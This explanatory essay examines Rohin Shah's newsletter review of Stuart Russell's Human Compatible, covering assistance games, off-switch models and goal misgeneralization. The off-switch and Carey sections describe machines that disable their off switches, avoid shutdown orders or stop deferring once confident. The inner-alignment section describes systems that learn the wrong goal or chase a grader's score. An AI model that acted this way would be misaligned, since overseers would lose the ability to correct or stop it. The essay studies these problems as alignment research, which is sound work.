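# Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter reviews of Human Compatible and other books on AI safety

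## The newsletter and the argument of Human Compatible

The *Alignment Newsletter* was a digest of research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out the first issue in April 2018. Most entries covered papers and blog posts, but Shah also reviewed a few books. In October 2019 he devoted a bonus issue (AN #69) to *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* and a handful of related works. Stuart Russell, who wrote the book, is a Berkeley professor and co-author of an AI textbook used at more than 1,300 universities. In 2020 Shah also reviewed *The Precipice*, *Engineering a Safer World* and *The Alignment Problem*.

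In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the usual way of building AI is a mistake. Engineers give a machine an objective, and the machine pursues it as well as it can. That works until the machine is very capable and the objective is slightly wrong. He proposes machines that pursue people's objectives, start out unsure what those are, and keep learning about them from what people do. Rohin Shah, in AN #69 (2019), agreed with the central idea but doubted that it would be enough.

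### The reviewer and his readers

Shah was a student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Russell, the book's author, founded and directed. Shah had started his PhD on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* CHAI also incubated the newsletter during 2018, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice the centre published the month before the review.

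The two men also shared a research programme. In AN #69, Shah listed *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, of which he was the first author, among the papers that had made progress on Russell's proposal. Russell cites the same paper in support of his case in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay restating the book's argument. None of this shows that Shah softened his verdict, and he spent most of his comment on the book disagreeing with it. But praise from a student at Russell's own centre is weaker evidence for the book than the same praise from a stranger, and Shah's disagreements deserve more weight because he had less reason to volunteer them.

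Shah wrote mainly for technical safety researchers and relied on jargon and intuitions that he expected them to share. He said in AN #69 that he had substantially reorganised the book for people who already knew the field, and that he had skipped large parts of it. Russell wrote for a general audience, though he also hoped to persuade AI specialists to "rethink their fundamental assumptions".

Much of what Shah skipped was Russell's reply to sceptics. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article by Russell based on one chapter of the book, answers people who hold that superhuman AI is impossible or too far off to worry about, or that a machine will have no urge to survive unless somebody builds one in. AN #69 covers the book's proposal and its open problems, but includes few of the arguments Russell aimed at his own colleagues.

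An entry in the newsletter had a summary, often followed by an opinion. Shah said in 2021 that the summary contained things the work's author would agree with, while the opinion gave his own beliefs, whether or not the author shared them. He usually left points he thought wrong out of the summary unless they were central to the work. He typically disagreed with those central points in the opinion, but he might stay silent if he had made the objection in an earlier issue or if explaining it would take too long. He often let authors comment on both parts before publication, and they mostly had small corrections.

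The inclusion of a claim in a summary therefore doesn't show that Shah believed it, and he may have left a claim out because he thought it wrong or just because he thought it unhelpful to his readers. The description came after all four book reviews, and Shah noted that his practice had drifted since the newsletter began, so it is only a rough guide to how he worked in 2019. AN #69 fits the description in at least one place, where Shah reported Russell's forecast of how AI will develop without comment in the summary, then rejected it in the opinion.

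In the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah also warns readers not to treat the newsletter as "an evaluation of people's work", because he chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment and was often mistaken about their importance even on that understanding.

### From gorillas to the off switch

Shah begins his account of the argument with how AI will develop. Russell thinks the bottleneck is ideas, not computing power, and that machines will need several conceptual breakthroughs, such as real understanding of language, learning that accumulates the way human culture does, and the ability to manage their own thinking. Robin Hanson's review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020) quotes Russell's timeline from the book as "say eighty years", with the warning that superintelligent AI could arrive suddenly if only one breakthrough were missing.

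Russell calculates that if AI raised everyone to the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The extra $674 trillion a year, discounted at 5%, has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion, the figure Shah reported. Even if machines did exactly what their owners wanted, AI would bring dangers, including automated surveillance, autonomous weapons and a slow loss of human competence as people hand everything over to machines. But the book's main subject is whether people could stay in control at all.

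Russell's gorilla problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage in which he explains that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The comparison is imperfect, since gorillas did not design humans. Shah wrote in his summary that because people do design the machines, they ought to have good arguments for why their design will not leave them in the gorillas' position.

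Russell thinks the present design of AI is a mistake. He calls it the "standard model", in which people build machines to optimise a fixed objective that they supply. On this view a machine is intelligent if we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and that the machine learns to maximise. The same approach is common well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility or profit. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the error to applying a human ideal to machines. It is reasonable for humans to pursue their own objectives because they are entitled to them, but this is a poor ideal for machines, which have no such entitlement.

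People cannot write their objectives down completely. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot that this included his food and his daughter. Russell has since given a modern version in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, in which a machine with the sole objective of preventing climate change might get rid of humans because they cause it. When a machine is weak, people can reset it, correct the objective and try again, as Russell explained on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). But giving a wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than its makers sets up something like a chess match that humanity would lose.

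Russell's evidence that this is already happening comes from social media. Platforms build algorithms to maximise clicks, and he argues that the algorithms do so by changing users, pushing them towards political extremes where their clicks are easier to predict. In the book he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Shah was more careful, writing that the algorithms had "arguably" done much damage. Russell softened his claim somewhat in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. His citation there for the manipulation claim is a magazine article he co-wrote. The example explains well how a simple objective could go wrong, but it is weak evidence of how much harm such algorithms have done.

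Russell argues that people cannot rely on switching off a machine that misbehaves. He gives the reason in what Shah guessed might be his most famous line: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone turns it off, so any plan that keeps it running scores better than one that does not. The same holds for almost any other goal. Some critics think that leaving out a survival instinct would solve the problem, but Russell stresses that the machine doesn't need one. Staying operational and acquiring resources are steps towards whatever goal it is pursuing.

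### Three principles

As a remedy, Russell first proposes a new definition, under which machines are beneficial if we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. He then gives three principles for designing them. Shah quoted these in full, and their wording matches that in Russell's later essay.

- **Purpose.** "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
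- **Uncertainty.** At the outset, the machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are".
- **Evidence.** Human behaviour is "the ultimate source of information" about what people prefer.

Russell's argument depends mostly on the machine being uncertain about what people want. His example on the Future of Life Institute podcast is a self-driving car whose passenger asks for the airport. Under the standard model, reaching the airport becomes the car's whole purpose, and the car never has a reason to ask questions because it already has all the information it treats as relevant. But the passenger may get a call that a child is in hospital, or may already have missed the last flight. A machine that treats the request as partial evidence about a much larger set of preferences has a reason to check before it acts. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish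 to do so suggests that it was about to do something they would dislike.

The designers also cannot remove the uncertainty by working harder on the objective, because people do not fully know their own preferences. Russell, for example, has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and he does not know whether he would like it.

Shah's summary does not mention that a machine's uncertainty about what people want would make no difference if the machine could never learn more about it. The machine could average over the possible objectives, weighting each by its probability, and pursue that average exactly as a standard machine pursues a fixed goal. Russell accepts this, but writes that his machines differ from standard ones because information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs.

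Russell stated the conclusion more strongly in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans", than he did later. *If We Succeed* claims only that an uncertain machine has a "nonnegative incentive" to let people switch it off, meaning that it does not expect to lose by doing so. The conclusion depends on the conditions of a formal model called the assistance game.

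Russell is optimistic that people will build AI this way, even though the standard model has so much momentum, because there is money in machines that learn what their users want. Shah gave an example from his own life, saying he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned his preferences about meeting times and then did all his scheduling.

### Reading preferences from behaviour

Russell interprets "behaviour" broadly to include choices, commands, requests, inaction, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. But behaviour is a poor guide to preferences. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that a chess player who lost had wanted to lose.

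Someone could take this further and claim that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wanted to lose all his games but kept winning because he chose his moves in a perfectly inverted way. His moves alone can't rule this out. Russell replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that such a reading makes the word "preference" meaningless, and that it is enough to assume people are minimally rational, in that they generally make the right choice when it is obvious. That assumption seems right for easy choices but helps less with large or unfamiliar ones, where a machine would most need to know what people want.

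Another problem is that people's actions are often parts of larger plans. Shah observed that while writing AN #69, he was not considering whether to become a fireman. His typing was a small part of finishing a newsletter, which was itself part of something larger, so a machine that took the typing as the best of every action open to him would infer far too much from it. Requests need similarly careful interpretation. Someone who asks for coffee usually believes that there is some nearby at a reasonable price, so if the only petrol station for 250 miles has none, the sensible response is to offer tea. Russell draws here on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how speakers mean more than they literally say.

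Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the preferences a person has then or the ones the same person will have in 2035. He also worries that a machine might quietly mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as he thinks social media algorithms already do. In his summary, Shah mentioned one possible solution: machines could learn what kinds of preference change people would accept.

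### More than one person

All of this concerns one person and one machine, and Russell is much less sure what to do about many people. Suppose everyone owned a machine loyal only to its owner. In an example Shah retold, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so her machine arranges for Ivan to be even later. Owners who care little about others would gain the most, since their machines could use plans that a considerate owner would rule out. Laws might prevent the worst of this, but a superintelligent machine could find endless ways to act antisocially without breaking them.

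A machine that cared equally about everyone would have the opposite defect. Nobody would buy it, because it would leave its owner to help people in greater need in Somalia.

Shah left out a compromise that Russell sketches in passages Hanson quotes from the book. A machine would keep some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to the price paid, and society would compensate owners for the help their machines give to others. Russell offers this tentatively and doesn't say how anyone would set the amounts, so Shah's conclusion that the move from one person to many remains unsolved is a fair report of the book.

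### What Shah accepted

Shah enjoyed *Human Compatible*. He liked seeing one person's views on the state of AI, its risks, possible solutions and governance tied together, which he seldom got to read. He agreed with "much of the book", and especially with "the conceptual switch" from machines that achieve their own objectives to machines that achieve ours. He stated this agreement in a few lines, without arguing for it, because he had decided to use the space for disagreements, so the length of his criticism is a poor measure of how much he and Russell disagreed.

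The endorsement is also limited to what AI research should aim for. Roughly, Shah accepted that aim but doubted that Russell's principles were enough to reach it.

His doubts depended a good deal on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data or reward. Engineers choose what to train such a system on, but they do not write its goals directly. Inner alignment is the problem of whether the finished system pursues the objective they trained it on or another that happened to do well in training. Shah disagreed with Russell on four points. He thought that learning alone might produce powerful AI without Russell's conceptual breakthroughs, and that choosing the right objective would leave inner alignment and other problems unsolved. He also thought that a model connecting behaviour to preferences would be extremely hard to get right, and that correcting its mistakes along the way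 might not be enough. Finally, he thought that social penalties might restrain the selfish use of machines even where laws could not.

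## What mathematical models show about uncertain machines and off switches

Russell's argument that uncertain machines will accept correction is based on two small mathematical models that he published with three colleagues in 2016. AN #69 covers both models and two criticisms of them. Shah's comments on these four pieces are his closest look at whether Russell's proposal would work.

### The assistance game

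*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Its reward function depends on a parameter, θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players start out knowing how likely each value of θ is, but only the human sees the actual value. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward.

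Researchers first called this a CIRL game and now call it an assistance game. It expresses Russell's three principles mathematically for one person and one machine. The shared reward can be for the human drinking coffee, so a robot that learns that a person likes coffee does not adopt the goal of drinking coffee itself.

Both players do better if the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach it, even though the rules don't mention teaching. In the paper's example, the two make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

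Suppose a person's θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that took this for ordinary behaviour would learn only that θ is below 0.5, and would probably make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot were absent is not, in general, the human's best strategy.

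### Why an uncertain machine waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering one action, whose payoff to the human is u. The human knows u, but the robot does not. If the robot acts without consulting the human, the expected payoff is E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

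A rational human allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is never worse on average than acting or shutting down. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. This result requires the human's choice to depend on u. If the robot thought the switch might go off at random, it would gain nothing by waiting.

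Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action when u is −20. Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that u is +10, and the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The expected value is then 9.7 for acting and only 8.89 for waiting, so the robot stops deferring, because the human would block a good action far more often than she would stop a bad one.

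| Robot's probability that u is +10 | Human error rate | Act | Shut down | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 10% | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.7 | 0 | 8.89 |

A robot should sometimes stop deferring to humans. If it is 99% confident that its action is right, a human error rate of about 2% is enough to make deferring the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

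They also calculated the robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². This incentive is σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action increases with u, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favours waiting only if her choices follow what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

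A robot with no idea what people want does not know which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

All of these results depend on assumptions. The robot expects to lose nothing by waiting if the human chooses well and the robot knows it, if the delay itself does no harm, and if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Such a proof can show which assumptions deference needs, but not that an actual machine meets them.

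*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) dropped the assumption about knowledge. In its example, an assistant has code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only which version the code was written for, and all four combinations are equally likely. Code written for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code written for 2.0 is worth 5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes.

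If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The best strategy therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. Giving the human more information, or the machine less, can even make the machine defer less often. The user in this example is better off, but there is no guarantee that the machine will always ask.

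### When the game goes on

Shah agreed with "the broad thrust" of the off-switch paper but raised what he called a nitpick. The game ends as soon as the human makes her choice, whereas a real machine that stays on keeps interacting with people. The machine might therefore disable its off switch, do something it is fairly sure is harmless, such as nothing, and watch people until it understands what they want.

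The earlier illustration shows the appeal of this plan. With a 0.6 chance that u is +10 and a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 4.6. A robot that disabled the switch, watched until it knew u, and acted only if u was positive would expect 6, assuming that watching had no downside and would reveal u. Even if the human were perfectly rational, the robot might still prefer this plan, since being off is worth 0 and staying on might let it find something better to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the same possibility in their conclusion, as a limitation of a model in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information.

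Shah did not think this was obviously bad. The machine would do nothing until it had worked out how to be useful, which he called "hardly a catastrophic outcome". He thought really bad outcomes would come only if it grew confident in the wrong reward. That seems right for a machine that can tell what is harmless. But the plan also takes the switch away just when people want to use it, so they couldn't turn the machine off if it later turned out to be wrong.

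### Machines that are wrong about the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with this kind of fault. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

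The faulty machine always takes the risky action, because it expects a payoff of at least 2. Better information does not help, because even if the human's orders revealed that θ was 1, the machine would expect 54 from an action whose true payoff is −50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can make up. An off switch makes no difference, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey an order to shut down.

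Carey then tried forcing the machine to obey. With shutdown hard-coded, the human could earn 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and then switching off any machine that ignored the order. But when the machine could avoid the place where it would receive the shutdown order, the faulty version did, and the losses returned. A large reward for shutting down made the sound version shut down too, so it did no useful work. Compensating the machine for whatever it lost by shutting down worked only if avoiding the switch carried a small penalty, and failed if it brought a small gain.

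Carey concludes that people need a shutdown button for when every other safeguard has failed. The button should therefore rely on very little, perhaps one small verified module, and not on the machine's whole model of human preferences being correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk non-profit, made a related objection that doesn't depend on a programming error. As a machine learns about human preferences, its uncertainty shrinks until it has nothing more to gain from watching people. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective and has the same reason to resist being switched off. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that can predict this has a reason to protect itself beforehand, so it may stop deferring long before it stops learning. Shah described the same disable-and-learn strategy, but Yudkowsky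 expected it to end badly.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander illustrates the danger with a machine that has only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. If it asks about colours and learns that people's favourite is red, it will fill the universe with red paperclips, because nothing it can learn would suggest that people want something other than office supplies.

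Shah gave much the same answer to Carey and Yudkowsky. He argued that a machine with correct beliefs that had learned all it could would already know that people dislike being killed and like being happy, so letting it maximise its best estimate of the reward function should turn out well. The objections worried him only if "you can't even put a reasonable prior over the reward function" (a prior is the set of probabilities the machine starts with), and he thought that was a strong claim.

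Shah's reply holds if the truth is among the machine's hypotheses and the machine learns correctly. If such a machine resists shutdown because it expects to do people more good by staying on, switching it off would be a mistake by people's own standards, unless the machine's beliefs are wrong. A more capable machine should make fewer such errors. But Carey's point still applies, because people want an off switch mainly for the cases where the machine's beliefs are wrong. The strength of Shah's reply therefore depends on how likely those cases are and how bad they would be.

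### Russell's answer and what it leaves out

Shah reported Russell's answer that a machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis about what people want. It could begin with fairly simple hypotheses and add more as the existing ones explained people's behaviour less well. Eventually it might fall back on a "universal prior", which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express.

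Shah thought this could work in principle, but he worried that it might take too much computation and was unsure how it would handle preferences that change. Russell also wanted researchers to study both problems. The second problem is already in the definition of the game, where θ never changes.

Researchers have reduced the computation needed to solve these games. The 2016 CIRL paper showed that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single player, which is much easier than the general case but still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave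 the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated versions of these games. These results make it easier to solve a game that somebody has already specified. Reasoning over every conceivable human preference is a much larger task, and no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly.

A wide prior also does not correct the machine's model of how behaviour depends on preferences, and Shah expected that model to be extremely hard to get right. He noted that fully updated deference could be a problem if the model were wrong, even with a good prior, but he was not sure whether Yudkowsky meant to include that case.

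Suppose a woman prefers fruit to cake but out of habit takes cake seven times in ten. A machine starts with equal odds on the two preferences and assumes that people pick what they prefer 90% of the time. Each choice therefore multiplies by nine the odds that she prefers the food she took. After seven cakes and three pieces of fruit, the machine puts the odds that she prefers cake at 9⁴ (6,561) to 1. It never gave her true preference zero probability, but if her habit continues, watching her for longer will make it more certain that she prefers cake.

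The machine might detect that she is less consistent than it had assumed and consider more hypotheses, as Russell suggests. Two explanations would then fit her behaviour equally well. She may prefer cake and choose wrongly 30% of the time, or prefer fruit and choose wrongly 70% of the time. As with Kasparov's chess moves, her choices alone are not enough to determine which is true, so the machine needs other information about people.

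Shah had worked on this problem himself. Filan (2020) interviewed him about a paper he co-wrote on learning people's biases and goals at the same time. Programmers can't simply write down these biases, because nobody knows exactly how people fall short of their goals.

A machine with a wrong model of a person can harm the person it is meant to help. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations of people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. Machines that correctly modeled how these people were learning improved the results of most of them. Machines that modeled people as already knowing the best option and making only random mistakes could leave them worse off than no help.

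A machine can also go wrong by ignoring the possibility that a person is trying to teach it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a machine that assumes people act as if it were not there. If an action is the best one for two different goals, the machine can't be sure from seeing it which goal the person has, however rational she is. For example, someone who fills a kettle may want tea or coffee. The paper treats this limit on what the machine can infer as a basic limit on alignment and links it to machines that resist correction.

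### How well Shah's reply holds up

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at CHAI, raised a broader worry in a review, *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*. Turner accepted that a machine which had fully worked out a person's behaviour might be safe if it could extract her preferences from that behaviour. But Turner argued that the approach needs many components to be "right enough", including the models of human action, belief and error. The machine also has to identify the person within its own model of the world, which may not divide things up as its designers do. If it picks out something slightly different from the person, it will serve the preferences of that other thing.

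Turner preferred a design that estimates how highly a person would rate each action after long thought and takes the action with the highest rating. Errors in the estimate would probably make the machine less useful without turning it against anyone. A reader replied that this design must also learn what a particular person would conclude after long thought, so its advantage was unclear. Turner answered that the designs should be compared by how they fail. This point is a fair criticism of Shah's reply, which explains why a machine with good beliefs would be safe but barely covers one whose beliefs are slightly wrong.

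Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this case in an exchange that Alexander published. Russell said that a machine could be certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better possibility zero probability. He added that if the machine's idea of human preferences were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still probably be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky replied that, under any learning rule anyone knows how to write down, the machine's final estimate of human values would be so far off that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

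Russell's first point is too strong, since the cake example produces near-certainty in a false preference without any zero probabilities. His second is true by definition, because he measured the error by how much value people would lose. It doesn't show that a small mistake in describing preferences would lose people little value once a powerful machine acted on it. Yudkowsky didn't prove the opposite either. He asserted that every known rule would fail, but didn't work through the rules. Alexander didn't say who was right, but thought the disagreement depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

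Russell also disputed the charge that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level. He compared it to writing a correct algorithm for square roots, which he said is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a good rule for learning preferences would be progress towards a machine that people never need to stop, but said it would not make a faulty machine any easier to stop. Like Russell's, Shah's defence of the approach explains why people might not need the switch.

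Shah continued to see value in assistance games. In a 2020 paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, he and his co-authors compared them with methods in which a machine first learns a reward function and then acts on it. In Garber and colleagues' summary of the paper's argument, assistance combines learning and acting in a single policy, so behaviour such as teaching and asking questions can emerge. For instance, a machine planning a trip could book the flight its user needs in any case and leave the choice of hotel until she has time to answer a question. This argument is about usefulness, so it can hold even if assistance games never solve the shutdown problem.

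Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of both 2016 papers, has also made modest claims for them. In an interview with Filan (2021), he agreed that assistance games are a method of analysis that helps designers notice when they have specified a goal badly. According to a summary in the *Alignment Newsletter* issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he saw CIRL as defining what it means for a human and a machine to act rationally together, and acknowledged clear mismatches between the model and reality.

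## Shah's disagreements about how AI would be built and used

In the off-switch models, someone has written down the machine's goals and beliefs. Shah doubted that people would build powerful AI that way, and two of his other disagreements with Russell follow from that doubt. A third is about how people would treat one another once everyone had such machines.

### Breakthroughs or learning alone

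The breakthroughs Shah listed in AN #69 were in language and common sense, cumulative learning, managing mental activity, and discovering hierarchy. With hierarchy, a plan to attend a conference can consist of a few large steps instead of millions of muscle movements.

Russell didn't know how long these would take, or whether others would be needed afterwards. Shah could imagine powerful AI coming from "learning alone". He pointed to AI-GAs, a proposal by the computer scientist Jeff Clune to use learning algorithms to produce general AI, including its network design and training tasks. Shah thought that OpenAI and DeepMind implicitly shared this belief.

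Systems built on deep learning now do much of what Russell's list requires. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which required skill with both language and earlier mathematics.

There is also evidence that such systems can carry out longer plans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. The best model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took people around 50 minutes. The length of task that the best models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. These tasks involve many steps that are useful only because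 of what comes later.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model partly learned to manage its mental activity. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for using the right format, without giving it examples of good reasoning. Its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, it began to write longer reasoning and revisit its earlier steps, though nobody had programmed it to do either.

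This training method was a breakthrough in the ordinary sense, since it relied on a research idea that was not in wide use when Russell wrote. But the idea was about how to train a model, and the model then learned for itself when to check its work. Russell's list suggests that people would first have to understand how a mind manages its own thinking. If that is what he meant, the DeepSeek result favours Shah.

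Russell has remained sceptical of scaling. He told *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the benefits of conventional scaling, or training larger models on more data, had levelled off about a year before. He also thought it was a mistake to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published that month, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities.

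Russell had reasons beyond the pace of progress. He co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go system far stronger than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge stones that formed a ring. A system can therefore play extremely well without having learned a concept that any amateur knows.

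Russell was right that progress would not come from scaling alone, since much of it later came from new kinds of training. But Shah was more accurate about the form it would take, because the new abilities are mostly in trained networks, whose designers can't directly see what the system is trying to do.

### When a system learns a different goal

Shah thought *Human Compatible* gave the impression that AI would be safe if it optimised the right objective, at least with one human and one machine. He expected other problems, and named inner alignment first. He noted that it arises only in systems produced by learning, and suspected it would not apply to the kind of AI Russell expected. Fellow students at CHAI were also working on robustness and on making systems easier to inspect.

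In 2019 the case for inner alignment was mostly theoretical. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave a simple demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021). They trained an agent to run past obstacles in a video game and collect a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

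The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But during training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour and so earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the error much less common. In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys. During training, chests outnumbered keys, and the agent learned to collect every key it could. It kept doing so in levels with far more keys than chests.

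Shah led a follow-up, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which included an example from the language model Gopher. The researchers showed Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates a sum such as x + y. Each sum had two unknowns, and the computer prompted the user for both values before answering. When the researchers then gave Gopher a sum with no unknowns, it still generated a question, such as what the value of 6 was.

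In Russell's proposal, machines are supposed to ask questions because they are uncertain about what people want. Gopher could have seemed to be doing the same when it asked for information it needed, but it also asked questions when there was nothing to find out. A system that defers to people during training may likewise have learned to defer without being uncertain about what they want.

These errors are harmless and easy to spot, and more varied training fixes at least one of them. A harder case would be a system that learned to get high scores from whatever grades its work, whether or not people wanted the result.

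Varied training may do less to prevent this, because pleasing the grader earns reward in every task, whereas running to the right earns reward only when the coin is there. Seeking high scores would still be a long way from planning to deceive people or take control.

A system like that would fit Russell's diagnosis. He argued that machines should not have fixed objectives that stand in for what people want, and a grader's score is such an objective. The coin experiment is better evidence for Shah, because its designers rewarded exactly what they wanted and the agent still learned something else.

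### Social penalties when everyone has AI

Russell worried that a superintelligent machine serving one person would find ways to harm others without breaking the law. Shah agreed that this would happen if a single person suddenly acquired such a machine. But he thought that if everyone had one, the present system of social penalties for breaking norms "may scale up naturally". For example, if Harriet's machine delayed Ivan to cover for her lateness, Ivan's machine might work out what had happened, and Harriet would have to explain herself to Ivan and their colleagues.

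Shah said the outcome would depend on whether AI did more to help people violate norms or to help them detect and punish violations. Nobody has been able to test this with superintelligent machines, and there is little evidence from weaker ones.

Some of the evidence favours Russell. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported from a die roll. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, such as making more money or being more accurate, only 12% to 16% were honest. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the lie, or even ask for it. But the experiment didn't give anyone a machine for catching cheats, so it covers only half of Shah's question.

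*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), a study of AI agents without any humans, offers a little support for the other half. Copies of a model played a game in which they could give resources to one another and see how others had behaved. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, and did even better when they could spend resources to punish others. Groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not make good use of punishment. These are old models playing a simple game, and the researchers decided what each agent could see, whereas in ordinary life the hard part is often finding out who did what.

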